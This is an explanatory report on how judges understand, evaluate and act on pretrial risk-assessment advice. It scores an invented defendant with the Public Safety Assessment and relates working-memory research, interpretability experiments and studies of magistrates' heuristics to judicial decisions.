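# How judges and other experts understand and act on algorithmic advice

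## What does an algorithm give a judge, and what would it mean to understand it?

In many criminal courts, judges deciding on release or sentence receive advice that a computer has worked out from data about the defendant, and parole boards receive it too. The advice usually comes from a risk assessment instrument, which estimates how likely a person is to miss court or be arrested again. These instruments are one kind of decision aid, a tool that gives people a score, a recommendation or a text for a decision they still make themselves. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research and note that most of it comes from the United States.

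Judges receive algorithmic advice in several forms. Some get only a score on a short scale. Others get a category such as "high risk", which someone has defined by choosing a cutoff in a range of probabilities. That choice is a value judgment, since a lower cutoff flags more of the people who will fail and also more of those who would have done fine. Many courts add a recommended release condition, such as a monthly call with a pretrial officer. The bench card from New York City's Criminal Justice Agency (CJA, 2026) puts most of this on one sheet. It shows a score out of 25, the estimated number of people per 100 with that score who return for every hearing (62 for a score of 12 to 15, 96 for a 25), and a recommendation that also depends on the charge. Some AI tools produce text instead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list document summaries, transcription and document assembly among the other uses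 of AI that courts have adopted or are considering.

Courts provide all of this on the assumption that a judge can understand the output, assess its quality and use it. Working through one instrument in full helps show what that involves.

### One defendant, scored by hand

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a good example to study because its whole method is public. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 US jurisdictions. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports courts in using it. The PSA uses nine factors, all about the person's age, current charge and record, to produce two scores and a flag. The scores run from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for a new criminal arrest. The flag,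 for a new violent arrest, is either present or absent.

Daniel, an invented defendant, is 24. Police have arrested him for stealing a laptop. A shoplifting charge from the spring is still open, he has one misdemeanor conviction, and last year he missed one hearing, for which the court issued a warrant. He has never been convicted of a felony or a violent crime, or sentenced to 14 days or more in jail or prison. The points below follow the scoring rule in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means that the factor does not count toward that result.

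| Factor | Daniel | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | No | – | 0 of 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | No | – | – | 0 of 2 |
| Violent charge and age 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 of 1 |
| Charge pending at time of arrest | Yes | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 of 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 of 1 | – |
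| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 of 1 | – | 1 of 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | None | – | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Missed hearings, past two years | One | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | – |
| Missed hearing, longer ago | No | 0 of 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence of 14 days or more | No | – | 0 of 2 | – |
| Total points | | 4 of 7 | 5 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Reported result | | 4 | 4 | No flag |

The last row is converted from point totals. For missed court, totals of 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7 become scores of 1 to 6. For a new arrest, totals of 0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–13 become the same six scores. The violence flag appears at four points or more.

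The same fact can count for much more in one column than in another. Daniel's open shoplifting case supplies one of his four missed-court points but three of his five new-arrest points. The bands also leave out some detail by design. In *Evidence to Move Forward*, a study of how well the PSA predicts in Multnomah County, Oregon, Lovins and Magnuson (2026) explain that the PSA's developers put people with three and four missed-court points in the same band because they found no discernible difference between the two groups' outcomes.

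The weights come from logistic regression, a statistical method in which each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome by its odds ratio. The developers rounded these ratios to whole points to make scoring easier and to help the tool work in different places, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019). The table simplifies the regression because it adds points instead of multiplying odds ratios.

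To avoid human error, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) requires courts to compute the scores with software, not on paper. Each report must also show the nine answers next to the three scores, so a judge sees both without having to do the addition.

### From two scores to a recommendation

Daniel's two scores, both 4, become a recommendation only through a matrix, a grid with one score along each side. Each jurisdiction draws up its own matrix, and local officials decide what to write in each cell. In New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), Daniel's cell reads "PML 2", or pretrial monitoring level 2, which means one phone call and one face-to-face meeting a month.

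Separate rules about the charge can change the grid's recommendation. If police had arrested Daniel for carrying a handgun without a permit, his scores would be the same, but New Jersey's recommendation would rise to level 3, with calls and meetings every other week. A murder charge produces "No Release Recommended" whatever the scores. Officials write such rules because the PSA barely accounts for how serious the current charge is. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* gives the example of a person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge and scores very low.

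Other places fill in the matrix quite differently. The harshest entry in Multnomah County's matrix is a weekly phone call and perhaps one visit a month, because judges there use the PSA only to decide how closely to monitor people after deciding to release them. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research advises leaving detention out of the matrix, but New Jersey included it. Only the two scores and the flag are statistical, and local policy determines the rest, so a judge who takes "level 2" for a statistical finding has misread it.

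### Four explanations of the same advice

An explanation, in this field, is information about why a decision aid gave the output it gave. For Daniel it could take these forms:

- The full scoring rule: the table above and New Jersey's grid, with which anyone can recompute level 2 from his record.
- A list of the most influential factors: his pending charge and his recent missed hearing counted most.
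- A counterfactual explanation, which names a small change that would have altered the output: had no charge been pending when police arrested him, the recommendation would have been level 1, a monthly phone call and no meetings.
- A written rationale: "The defendant has an open case and recently missed court, so monthly contact should help him attend."

The full rule is available only because the PSA is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. With a model that has thousands of parameters, a judge would have only the other three.

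For a defendant with actual answers x and a model f with output y, a counterfactual explanation is the set of altered answers x′ closest to x for which f(x′) equals a different output y′. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, applied this definition to the PSA together with a local matrix. Because there were only nine factors, they could check every combination, keep the consistent ones that differed from the real defendant by a single edit, and identify those that changed the recommendation.

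The exercise shows that Daniel is right on a border, which is not apparent from the list of influential factors. He has five new-arrest points, the fewest that earn a score of 4, and four missed-court points, the most that earn a 4. Without the pending charge, or the missed hearing, or even the old misdemeanor, which ranks last among the three, he would drop to level 1. With a second recent missed hearing, he would go up to level 3. In theory this shows a judge how easily the recommendation could change, but the eight sitting judges in the study by Yacoby and colleagues ended up ignoring such statements.

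The written rationale is the easiest of the four to read, but it is also the hardest to check. A reader would need the scoring rule to tell whether the sentence about Daniel follows from the calculation or only sounds as if it does.

### Most of these tools are simple

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most judicial algorithms in use rely on classical statistics, adding up a handful of weighted factors. They could find only one working example of advanced machine learning in the field, a parole board in Pennsylvania that uses a random forest, which pools the results of many decision trees. The common description of judicial algorithms as black boxes is therefore misleading for most of those in use.

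Courts and corrections agencies use COMPAS, the best-known instrument after the PSA, to estimate whether a person will offend again. It is opaque for another reason, which is that Equivant (formerly Northpointe), the company that sells it, treats the specific factors as proprietary. A comparison of instruments by R Street Institute (2023) could therefore list only the broad categories of its inputs, such as criminal history, substance use, family, employment and living situation. Yet researchers who tried to reconstruct the calculation found something close to a linear model, which is another weighted sum. If they are right, a judge who had the weights could follow COMPAS about as easily as the PSA.

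With the PSA there is no secret at all. A judge who cannot say where a 4 came from lacks ten minutes with the table, or somebody to go through it with. The distinction matters for remedies. Disclosure cures secrecy and teaching cures unfamiliarity, whereas regulators who recommend explanations for high-stakes AI systems often have complexity in mind, which is the smaller part of the problem with the scores now in court. (AI systems that write text are a different matter, since nobody can add up their workings by hand.)

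### How often they are right

A simple tool is not necessarily accurate. The most obvious measure of accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can make a useless tool look accurate. If fewer than 5 in 100 people offend again, a tool that always predicts "no" is right more than 95 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore tend to report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who attended every hearing. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect tool an AUC of 1.

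Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. A 2022 review of nine instruments used in sentencing found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. Newer local results are at the low end. Lovins and Magnuson studied 7,077 people assessed between 2023 and 2025 and found an AUC of 0.633 for missed court overall, but only 0.587 for defendants facing felony charges. The instruments do better than chance but still rank many pairs of people in the wrong order.

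An AUC measures how well scores rank people, but a judge may care more about how often people with a given score miss court. In Multnomah County, 14.5 per cent of people with a missed-court score of 1 missed a hearing, compared with about 35 per cent of those with Daniel's score of 4 and 43 per cent of those with the maximum score of 6. At every score, most people did not miss court. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, found a steeper rise among 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico, from 10 per cent at a score of 1 to just over half at a 6. The two samples differ in several ways, so the gap is hard to interpret, but it is a reason not to read a 6 as a fixed probability. When a court first adopts the PSA, nobody there knows what rates its scores will correspond to locally.

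Violence is even harder to predict, partly because it is rare. Severson and colleagues found that the PSA was less accurate at predicting it, and Multnomah County decided to withhold the violence flag from judges for fear of misinforming them.

### Comprehending, evaluating and acting

"Understanding" an output like Daniel's can mean several things, and the research becomes much easier to follow once they are apart.

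Understanding an algorithm's output means knowing how it depends on the inputs. One can test this by changing the case and asking the judge what the algorithm would now produce. Before the main task, Yacoby and colleagues asked their judges what the model would recommend if the defendant had one fewer prior conviction. For Daniel, the answer is level 1.

Evaluating the advice means telling whether it is right in the case at hand. To test this ability, researchers need a set of cases in which they already know which advice is good and which is bad, perhaps because they planted the errors. The outcome of a single case isn't enough to show whether the advice was right. If Daniel comes to every hearing, his 4 was not necessarily a mistake, since most people with a 4 come to every hearing. If a judge detains him, nobody learns whether he would have come.

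Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use notation that shows what evaluating an instrument's advice requires. The instrument's prediction is f(X), where X stands for the recorded facts. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts that the instrument never receives and ε for noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's fatigue. A judge improves on the advice by using U, but ε also affects the prediction, and the two can feel alike to the judge.

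The test of acting, the last of the three, is whether judges make better decisions with the aid than without it. This requires a measure of "better", such as fewer missed hearings for the same number of people in jail. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the aids have so far had at most modest effects on what judges decide.

Succeeding at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. Suppose Daniel missed his hearing because he was in hospital. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), the missed hearing still counts, and staff can tell the judge the reason but may not change the score. If the missed hearing were not counted, both of Daniel's scores would fall to 3 and the recommendation would fall to level 1. A judge who has memorized the table will predict every output correctly but, if nobody mentions the hospital, will see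 no reason to doubt this one. A colleague who has never seen the table but asks Daniel why he missed the hearing will have good reason to doubt it.

A judge can also evaluate the advice well and still make a poor decision. The judge may rightly conclude that a defendant with low scores will return to court, but order monthly meetings anyway to be safe. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research cites two studies in which monitoring people with a low likelihood of failure either made no difference or was associated with worse results.

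A judge can also act well without understanding the instrument at all. If it predicts better than judges do, a judge who follows it blindly may improve on her own record. This is a serious argument for not worrying about explanations, but it assumes that the instrument really is better than the judge, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the evidence on that mixed. Following the instrument blindly also means ignoring whatever the judge knew and the instrument did not, which in Daniel's case was the hospital.

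Over-reliance means following a decision aid when its advice is wrong, as when the judge learns of the hospital stay and orders level 2 anyway. Under-reliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. It can be under-reliance or a justified correction, so counting overrides does not show how many were mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on the aid instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. Because it concerns how the judge reached the decision, it can occur even when the advice is sound, as when the judge sees "missed hearings: one" on the report and does not ask Daniel why.

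## How much of an explanation can a person hold in mind?

To understand Daniel's recommendation, a judge has to relate several facts to one another: his open case, his missed hearing, the points assigned to each, and the grid that turns two scores into level 2. People do this in working memory, the small store in which they hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Its size limits how much of an explanation a judge can hold in mind at once, but research on memory does not show that judges cannot follow explanations with more than a handful of parts.

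### Seven items or four

The best-known estimate of how many items a person can hold in mind, "seven, plus or minus two", comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven* (1956). Miller described experiments in which people heard a list at one item per second and repeated it. They could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) but only about five one-syllable English words.

A binary digit carries one bit of information, a decimal digit 3.3 bits, and a word drawn from a list of 1,000 about ten. Seven decimal digits carry about 23 bits, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, people who can remember seven digits should manage only two or three words. They manage about five, so the limit applies mainly to the number of items, however much information each one carries. Miller called these units chunks, meaning groups of items that a person holds in working memory as one unit.

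People can remember more by grouping items into bigger chunks. Miller reported an experiment by Sidney Smith, who taught 20 people to group binary digits and rename each group. In groups of three, for example, 101 becomes 5 and 000 becomes 0, so 18 binary digits become six digits. After five or ten minutes of study, everyone could recall longer strings, but the improvement was smaller than Smith expected. He then drilled himself until he could repeat about 40 binary digits without error. Miller concluded that the renaming has to be almost automatic, because a person who is still working out one group loses part of the next.

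Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that seven is too high because people in ordinary memory tests group and rehearse the items. He looked for tests that prevent this, such as showing people a large array of items they have no time to group, or making them keep repeating a single word during the list. In such tests people hold three to five chunks, about four on average. Cowan listed seven opposing views, including that memory fades with time instead of filling up and that the limit differs from task to task. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024), researchers still disagree about how to define and measure the limited resource. Four is best taken as a rough average for items a person cannot group.

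When people exceed the limit, they often mix up the items they were given. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember word lists of different lengths and then tested them on one word. Longer lists led to more errors, but people mostly confused the right word with another word from the same list and very rarely with a word that was not on it. Oberauer proposes that the limit applies to bindings, the temporary links between an item and its place. A judge who has just heard how the PSA scored Daniel might likewise remember that some fact earned three points but attach them to his missed hearing instead of his pending charge.

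### What experience adds

The classic evidence that experts hold bigger chunks in mind comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave a master, a good amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at positions from the middle of real games, each with about 25 pieces. The master then placed about 16 pieces correctly from memory, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions. Chase and Simon inferred that the master's short-term memory holds as few items as everyone else's, but that each item is a familiar group of pieces.

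The 1973 study had only three players, but later work supports its main idea. *Expert Chess Memory*, a replication, confirmed that players recall pieces in chunks and found that masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study. The result for random boards has held up less well. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes experts with superior memory even for random material from their own field.

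By analogy, a judge who has held bail hearings for years may take in "open case, recent missed hearing" as a single familiar pattern. But she would not know the PSA's weights unless she had also studied the table. Chunking can also lose detail. "A 4" is easy to remember, but it doesn't show that Daniel is at the edge of his band.

Chase and Simon also gave their players a copying task, in which they could look back at the board as often as they liked. The beginner had to remember only what he had seen in his last glance, not the whole position. Cowan excluded tasks like this from his estimates because people who can look again can replace what they are holding in memory. His limit therefore applies to what people can hold and relate at once, not to what they can read from a page one part after another.

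### Counting what a judge must hold

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on working memory. Some of it comes from the material and some from how it is presented. Daniel's missed-court score depends on four factors however the court displays it, but a report that puts the answers on one page and the points on another makes the reader remember each answer while finding its points. Researchers estimate load indirectly, from how long people take, how many mistakes they make, how much they remember and how hard they say the task was.

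Counting the items a judge must hold in mind gives a rough idea of the load in Daniel's case, though the counts depend on what she already knows. Suppose she checks his missed-court score with the scoring table on her desk. At each row she holds the running total, Daniel's answer and the points it earns. That makes three items, two of which she can drop before the next row. Checking both scores and the violence flag takes 16 such steps and three conversions, which is tedious, but no step exceeds the limit. Without the table, the missed-court score alone would require her to remember four answers and the points for each, along with the running total and the bands that convert it. A judge who had not already learned the rule would probably lose track.

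Now suppose the court used a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, five levels deep. A full tree of that depth has 31 questions and 32 endpoints, but any one defendant passes through only five questions. With the tree on paper, the judge only has to keep her place. To give the whole reason from memory afterwards, she has to hold five linked answers in mind, which is more than Cowan's average. Finding out how easily the result could have changed takes longer. Changing the first answer leads to a new branch with four more questions, changing the second leads to three more, and so on, so trying all five single changes adds ten questions.

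Counterfactual explanations spare the judge that work by giving her the results. Here are four for Daniel, with the scores that lie behind them:

| Change to Daniel's record | Missed-court score | New-arrest score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | Level 2 |
| No pending charge | 4 | 2 | Level 1 |
| No recent missed hearing | 3 | 3 | Level 1 |
| No misdemeanor conviction | 4 | 3 | Level 1 |
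| A second recent missed hearing | 5 | 4 | Level 3 |

Each statement is easy to understand on its own because it pairs one change with one result. To compare all four, a judge has to hold five items in mind, the four pairs and the actual recommendation. If she notices that three of the changes have the same result, she needs only two chunks, the three changes that lower the level and the one that raises it. The table makes this grouping easy to see, but if a screen displayed the statements one at a time, she would have to work it out in her head.

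If she also wants to know why the changes have these effects, she must consider eight more scores, and a single change can affect both columns. Removing the misdemeanor conviction takes a point from both totals, but only the new-arrest score falls, because missed-court totals of three and four are in the same band. Few people would remember all of this without the page in front of them.

### What happens when explanations get longer

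Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), suggested that the number and form of the chunks in an explanation affect how useful it is. Researchers based mainly at Harvard University then tested this idea in two rounds of experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants read if-then rules that supposedly explained why a computer had recommended certain meals or medicines to an alien. The researchers chose aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

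In the earlier round, reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan and colleagues asked participants to check whether a recommendation was consistent with the rules. They recruited 600 people and analysed the answers of 452. The rules ran from two to ten lines and introduced up to five new concepts, such as "windy", which one set of rules defined as "checking the news or coughing". Participants took three to four seconds longer to answer correctly for each extra line and five to eight seconds longer for each new concept, but their accuracy changed little.

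Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the checking task and added two others: predicting a recommendation from the rules, and working out whether changing one circumstance would alter the verdict on a recommendation. In this round, each new concept added about six seconds to response time, and each extra line about one. The exact times differ between the rounds, but in both a new concept added more time than another line. Neither an explanation's length nor its concepts had a significant effect on accuracy.

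The researchers had expected that naming a recurring group of conditions would help people, as a chunk should, but names slowed them down by 8 to 15 seconds across the two rounds. This may be partly because each definition adds a line to search. Smith's experiment with binary digits suggests another reason: readers still have to translate a term they learned a minute ago, so it is not yet a chunk. If that is right, a court that invents a label such as "PML 2" shortens its reports immediately but makes them easier to read only after judges have had practice with the label.

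The questions about a changed circumstance were the hardest. In the experiments on length, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer than prediction questions, and the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high. If nine in ten people answered a prediction question correctly, six or seven in ten would get the changed-circumstance question right. This gives some support for providing judges with ready-made counterfactuals, since people evidently find it hard to work them out from the rules.

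These experiments probably understate the difficulty, though. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because they excluded everyone who failed the practice questions. They also told participants to put accuracy before speed and kept the rules on the screen. Under these conditions, people will take longer over complex explanations, but the results do not show what happens when they run out of time.

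### When seeing the model makes errors harder to spot

Participants in the alien experiments only had to follow the rules, not judge whether they were good. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both abilities in four experiments, in which a total of 3,800 laypeople, again recruited online, estimated apartment prices with the help of a model.

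The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some had a model that used two facts about an apartment, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had a model that used eight. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only its prediction. Another group had no model. Everyone could see all eight facts about every apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments.

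Participants who saw the weights of the two-fact model understood it best, as measured by how well they guessed its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people given the eight-fact model with its weights hidden followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have helped, because people who adjusted the predictions made them worse on average.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, and so predicted far too high a price. Participants who could see the weights understood the model better but corrected this error less than those who could not. This weaker correction appeared again when the researchers cut prices to a tenth, closer to the US median, and repeated the experiment with 750 new participants.

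Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had drawn people's attention away from the unusual number of bathrooms. Two further results fit this explanation. When 1,000 new participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, those who then saw the weights corrected the error as well as the others did. In the last experiment, with 800 people, the weights again made people worse at correcting the error, but the difference essentially disappeared when a red message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

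The researchers call this information overload, but they did not measure mental load. The last experiment used only the two-fact model. Two weights should not fill a memory that holds four chunks, so distraction may be a better word. Overload fits another finding better. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output, strayed furthest from its advice and made the largest pricing errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it deserves less confidence.

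The bathrooms in this experiment resemble Daniel's hospital stay. A judge who is checking 16 entries in a scoring table may be less likely to ask about a fact that is not in it. It is unclear whether the effect carries over to judges, because the participants had no professional experience of valuing apartments and little to lose.

### Designing for a lower load

Some researchers have tried to design models that account for how much a reader can take in. In a generalized additive model, the prediction is a sum of curves, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ), with one curve for each factor. If every curve is a straight line, this is an ordinary weighted sum. Letting the curves bend makes the model more accurate but gives the reader more to take in. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) presents a compromise between a simple model with few factors and a full set of curves.

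According to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, an account from the researchers' own university, they estimated the number of visual chunks in a display and calibrated the estimate against reading time. They then compared the compromise with both alternatives in a user study, measuring load, memory for the explanation and the ability to apply it to new cases. The university reports that the design reduced load. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) studied how features of such curves, for instance the number of peaks and troughs, relate to the load that 57 participants perceived.

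If memory limits comprehension, people with a larger working memory should get more out of explanations. Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues (2025), in *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, tested whether such people place more importance on understanding AI decisions, but not whether they get more out of explanations. They tested 215 German adults on remembering the positions of three to six numbers in a grid, then described three AI systems and asked how important it was to understand each one's decisions. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating was 7.3 for detecting skin cancer, 7.6 for setting car insurance premiums and 6.2 for choosing social media posts. Working memory was unrelated to any of these ratings, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.01.

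Liebherr and colleagues measured how much people want AI explanations, not how well they can use them. Nobody in the study used an AI system or read an explanation, so the data cannot confirm the researchers' suggestion that participants generally had enough working memory to understand AI explanations.

### From memory limits to judges

People can hold about four chunks in mind, and many models have more than four interacting parts, so a judge will not grasp a large model all at once. She can still understand it by working through it in steps. With the scoring table in front of her, she can check Daniel's score without ever holding more than three items in mind, and with practice some of the steps become single chunks. She also need not do the checking herself. Software adds up the points, and a clerk can go through the nine answers before the hearing and report anything odd.

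The argument is stronger for evaluation. To see that the hospital stay matters, the judge has to connect a fact from outside the report with three facts in it: the PSA counted the missed hearing, the missed hearing added points to both totals, and Daniel's scores are at the edge of their bands. She has to hold all of these in mind at once, and the table prompts her to look up only some of them. It won't help if a clerk tells her only that the score is correct, but she will have something to ask about if the clerk points out that a single missed hearing decided the level and that there may have been a reason for it.

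None of the experiments in this section tested judges. The participants were people repeating lists, three chess players and online workers. *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) measured cognitive load and task performance in 271 prospective physicians who used AI explanations. Researchers could use the same methods to study judges.

Such a study would have to reproduce the pace of a courtroom, because most things that relax the memory limit take time. Lage and colleagues measured six seconds per new concept, so nine unfamiliar factors would add 54 seconds of reading, nearly a third of a three-minute hearing. That is a rough extrapolation, since they tested no more than five concepts, on people who had nothing else to do. A judge also has to listen to the lawyers and watch the defendant while she reads, and what they say takes up some of the same limited memory. Unless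 someone has gone through the report beforehand, she will have to pick a few items from it and leave the rest.

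## How do judges and other experts decide without an algorithm?

Even without an algorithm, judges may decide by using only a few of the facts that bear on a decision, such as a missed hearing, and ignoring the rest. Psychologists call these facts cues, and they call a simple decision rule that uses few of them a heuristic. They have argued for decades about whether heuristics serve people well.

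### Two views of simple rules

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often estimate how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic) or by how closely the case resembles a type (the representativeness heuristic). These shortcuts usually work well enough, but they can mislead. Suppose a magistrate remembers a man who committed a robbery while on bail, because the newspapers covered it for a week. She will probably overestimate how often that happens, since defendants who came back to court as promised are harder to recall. Other magistrates who read the same newspapers lean the same way, so their errors don't cancel out across a court.

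Gerd Gigerenzer, the psychologist most closely associated with the opposing view, argues that ignoring information can make decisions better as well as faster. The best-known rule from his school is take-the-best. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, explain it using the example of judging which of two German cities has more people. A person goes through the cues in order of reliability, perhaps starting with whether she recognizes the name, and answers from the first cue that distinguishes the two cities, ignoring the rest.

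A simple rule can work because it has fewer weights to get wrong. Someone who weighs nine cues must learn nine weights from past cases, and if there are only a few dozen cases, the weights will partly reflect chance patterns in those cases. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, cite supporting results from other professions. In medicine, simple heuristics can rival complex statistical models, and military officers who learned simple rules decided as accurately as officers who learned more complex methods.

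Both schools accept that people often base decisions on only a few cues. The schools disagree about how often this makes the decisions less accurate. That depends on whether people use the right cues and have had any way to learn which cues are right.

### Can judges learn from experience?

Kahneman later worked through a similar disagreement with Gary Klein, a psychologist known for studying firefighters' good snap judgments. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must offer regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them from practice with prompt feedback. Chess players have both, since the rules never change and a bad move soon loses a piece.

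Bail decisions offer weak cues and little feedback. The modest accuracy of risk assessment instruments shows how weak the cues are. In *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, a doctoral thesis on English magistrates, Dhami (2001) explains that courts had no formal procedure for telling magistrates how their decisions turned out. Lay magistrates also sat only part-time, so a defendant who broke bail might well appear before someone else.

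The feedback a magistrate does get is also one-sided, because it can come only from the people she releases. If one of them commits a serious crime, she may read about it in the newspaper. This would tend to make her more cautious without making her more accurate.

Feedback is an even greater problem in sentencing, because it is unclear what the feedback should be. Leiser and Schatzberg point out that traffic judges lack a clear criterion for a good decision even if they know what happened to the people they sentenced. If a man drives drunk again after losing his licence for six months, that does not show whether a longer suspension, a fine or treatment would have been right.

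Judges without a clear standard may be more open to influences that have nothing to do with the case. One of these is anchoring, the pull of a number seen earlier on a later judgment. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before choosing a sentence in a written case. Those who rolled a high number chose longer sentences than those who rolled a low one. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich had earlier found anchoring and other biases among US federal magistrate judges, in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). Both studies used written scenarios, so they show that irrelevant numbers can sway legal professionals but not how strongly they do so in a courtroom. A risk score is also a number a judge may see before deciding, but unlike a dice roll, it carries some information about the defendant.

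To measure how much better bail decisions could be, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on New York City cases and simulated letting it choose whom to release (*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, 2018). The model combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Manchanda and colleagues report that, in the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent with no more people in jail, or jailing fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. Researchers running such a simulation have to estimate how the people whom judges jailed would have behaved if released, so the figures are less certain than they look.

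One common explanation of the gap is that judges give too much weight to the current charge, so they detain low-risk people facing serious charges and release high-risk people facing minor ones. This extra weight is a mistake if the judge should only predict whether a defendant will return. But Texas law, for example, lists the nature of the offence among the things magistrates should consider when they set bail.

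### One cue out of nine

Dhami's thesis contains the most detailed test of whether judges use heuristics at bail. In her first study, 81 magistrates decided 41 hypothetical cases on paper. Each case described nine cues:

- the defendant's gender, race and age
- the seriousness of the offence
- what the prosecution had requested
- previous convictions and bail record
- the strength of the prosecution's case
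- the defendant's ties to the community
- what the police had decided about bail.

She used 27 cases to work out each magistrate's rule and seven to test it. The remaining seven repeated earlier cases under new names. In the 27 cases, she combined the cues so that no two were correlated. Otherwise, a magistrate who reacted to weak community ties might have appeared to be reacting to age.

Dhami treated unconditional bail as lenient and both conditional bail and custody as punitive. She compared three models of how a magistrate decides. Under Franklin's rule, the magistrate gives each cue its own weight, adds up the weighted cues, and makes a punitive decision if the total reaches a threshold. Dawes' rule is the same except that every cue counts equally. Under the Matching Heuristic, the magistrate first looks at the cue that matters most to them. If it has a value they tend to treat harshly,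 such as a serious offence, they make a punitive decision and stop. If not, they may check other cues one at a time, up to a fixed number, and they grant unconditional bail if none has such a value.

| Model | Correct on the 27 cases used to fit it | Correct on the seven other cases | Magistrates for whom it alone did best on the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Heuristic | 74.0% | 65.6% | 33% |
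| Franklin's rule | 73.6% | 59.3% | 20% |
| Dawes' rule | 69.4% | 63.0% | 15% |

The best version of the Matching Heuristic used a single cue for 75.3 per cent of the magistrates and two cues for another 21 per cent. These percentages come only from comparing versions of the heuristic with one another. The heuristic beat both of its rivals outright for only a third of the magistrates.

The table also illustrates Gigerenzer's argument about weights. Franklin's rule was almost as accurate as the Matching Heuristic on the cases used to fit it, but its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on the new cases, while the heuristic's fell by about eight. Still, seven test cases per magistrate is very few. For 57 of the 81 magistrates, the model that did best on the fitting cases did not do best on the new ones, and even the Matching Heuristic mispredicted about a third of the new decisions.

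Different magistrates relied on different cues. According to the fitted heuristics, 23 per cent used previous convictions and bail record, 22 per cent the offence, 20 per cent the prosecution's request and 17 per cent the defendant's gender. When Dhami asked them to rank the nine cues by importance, only 13 of the 61 magistrates whose heuristic had one cue ranked that cue first. Magistrates tended to rank the legally relevant cues higher, and gender lower, than their decisions suggested.

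According to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*, a press report on the study, only a third of the magistrates were consistent when they saw the same case twice. This is a strict standard, since a magistrate who changed her decision on just one of the seven repeated cases counted as inconsistent. Yet the magistrates rated their certainty at 8.3 out of 10 on average, and the more confident ones were no more consistent than the others. The more experienced magistrates were no more consistent either, but they departed less often from the majority's decision. We would expect this if magistrates learn from their colleagues and not from what defendants go on to do.

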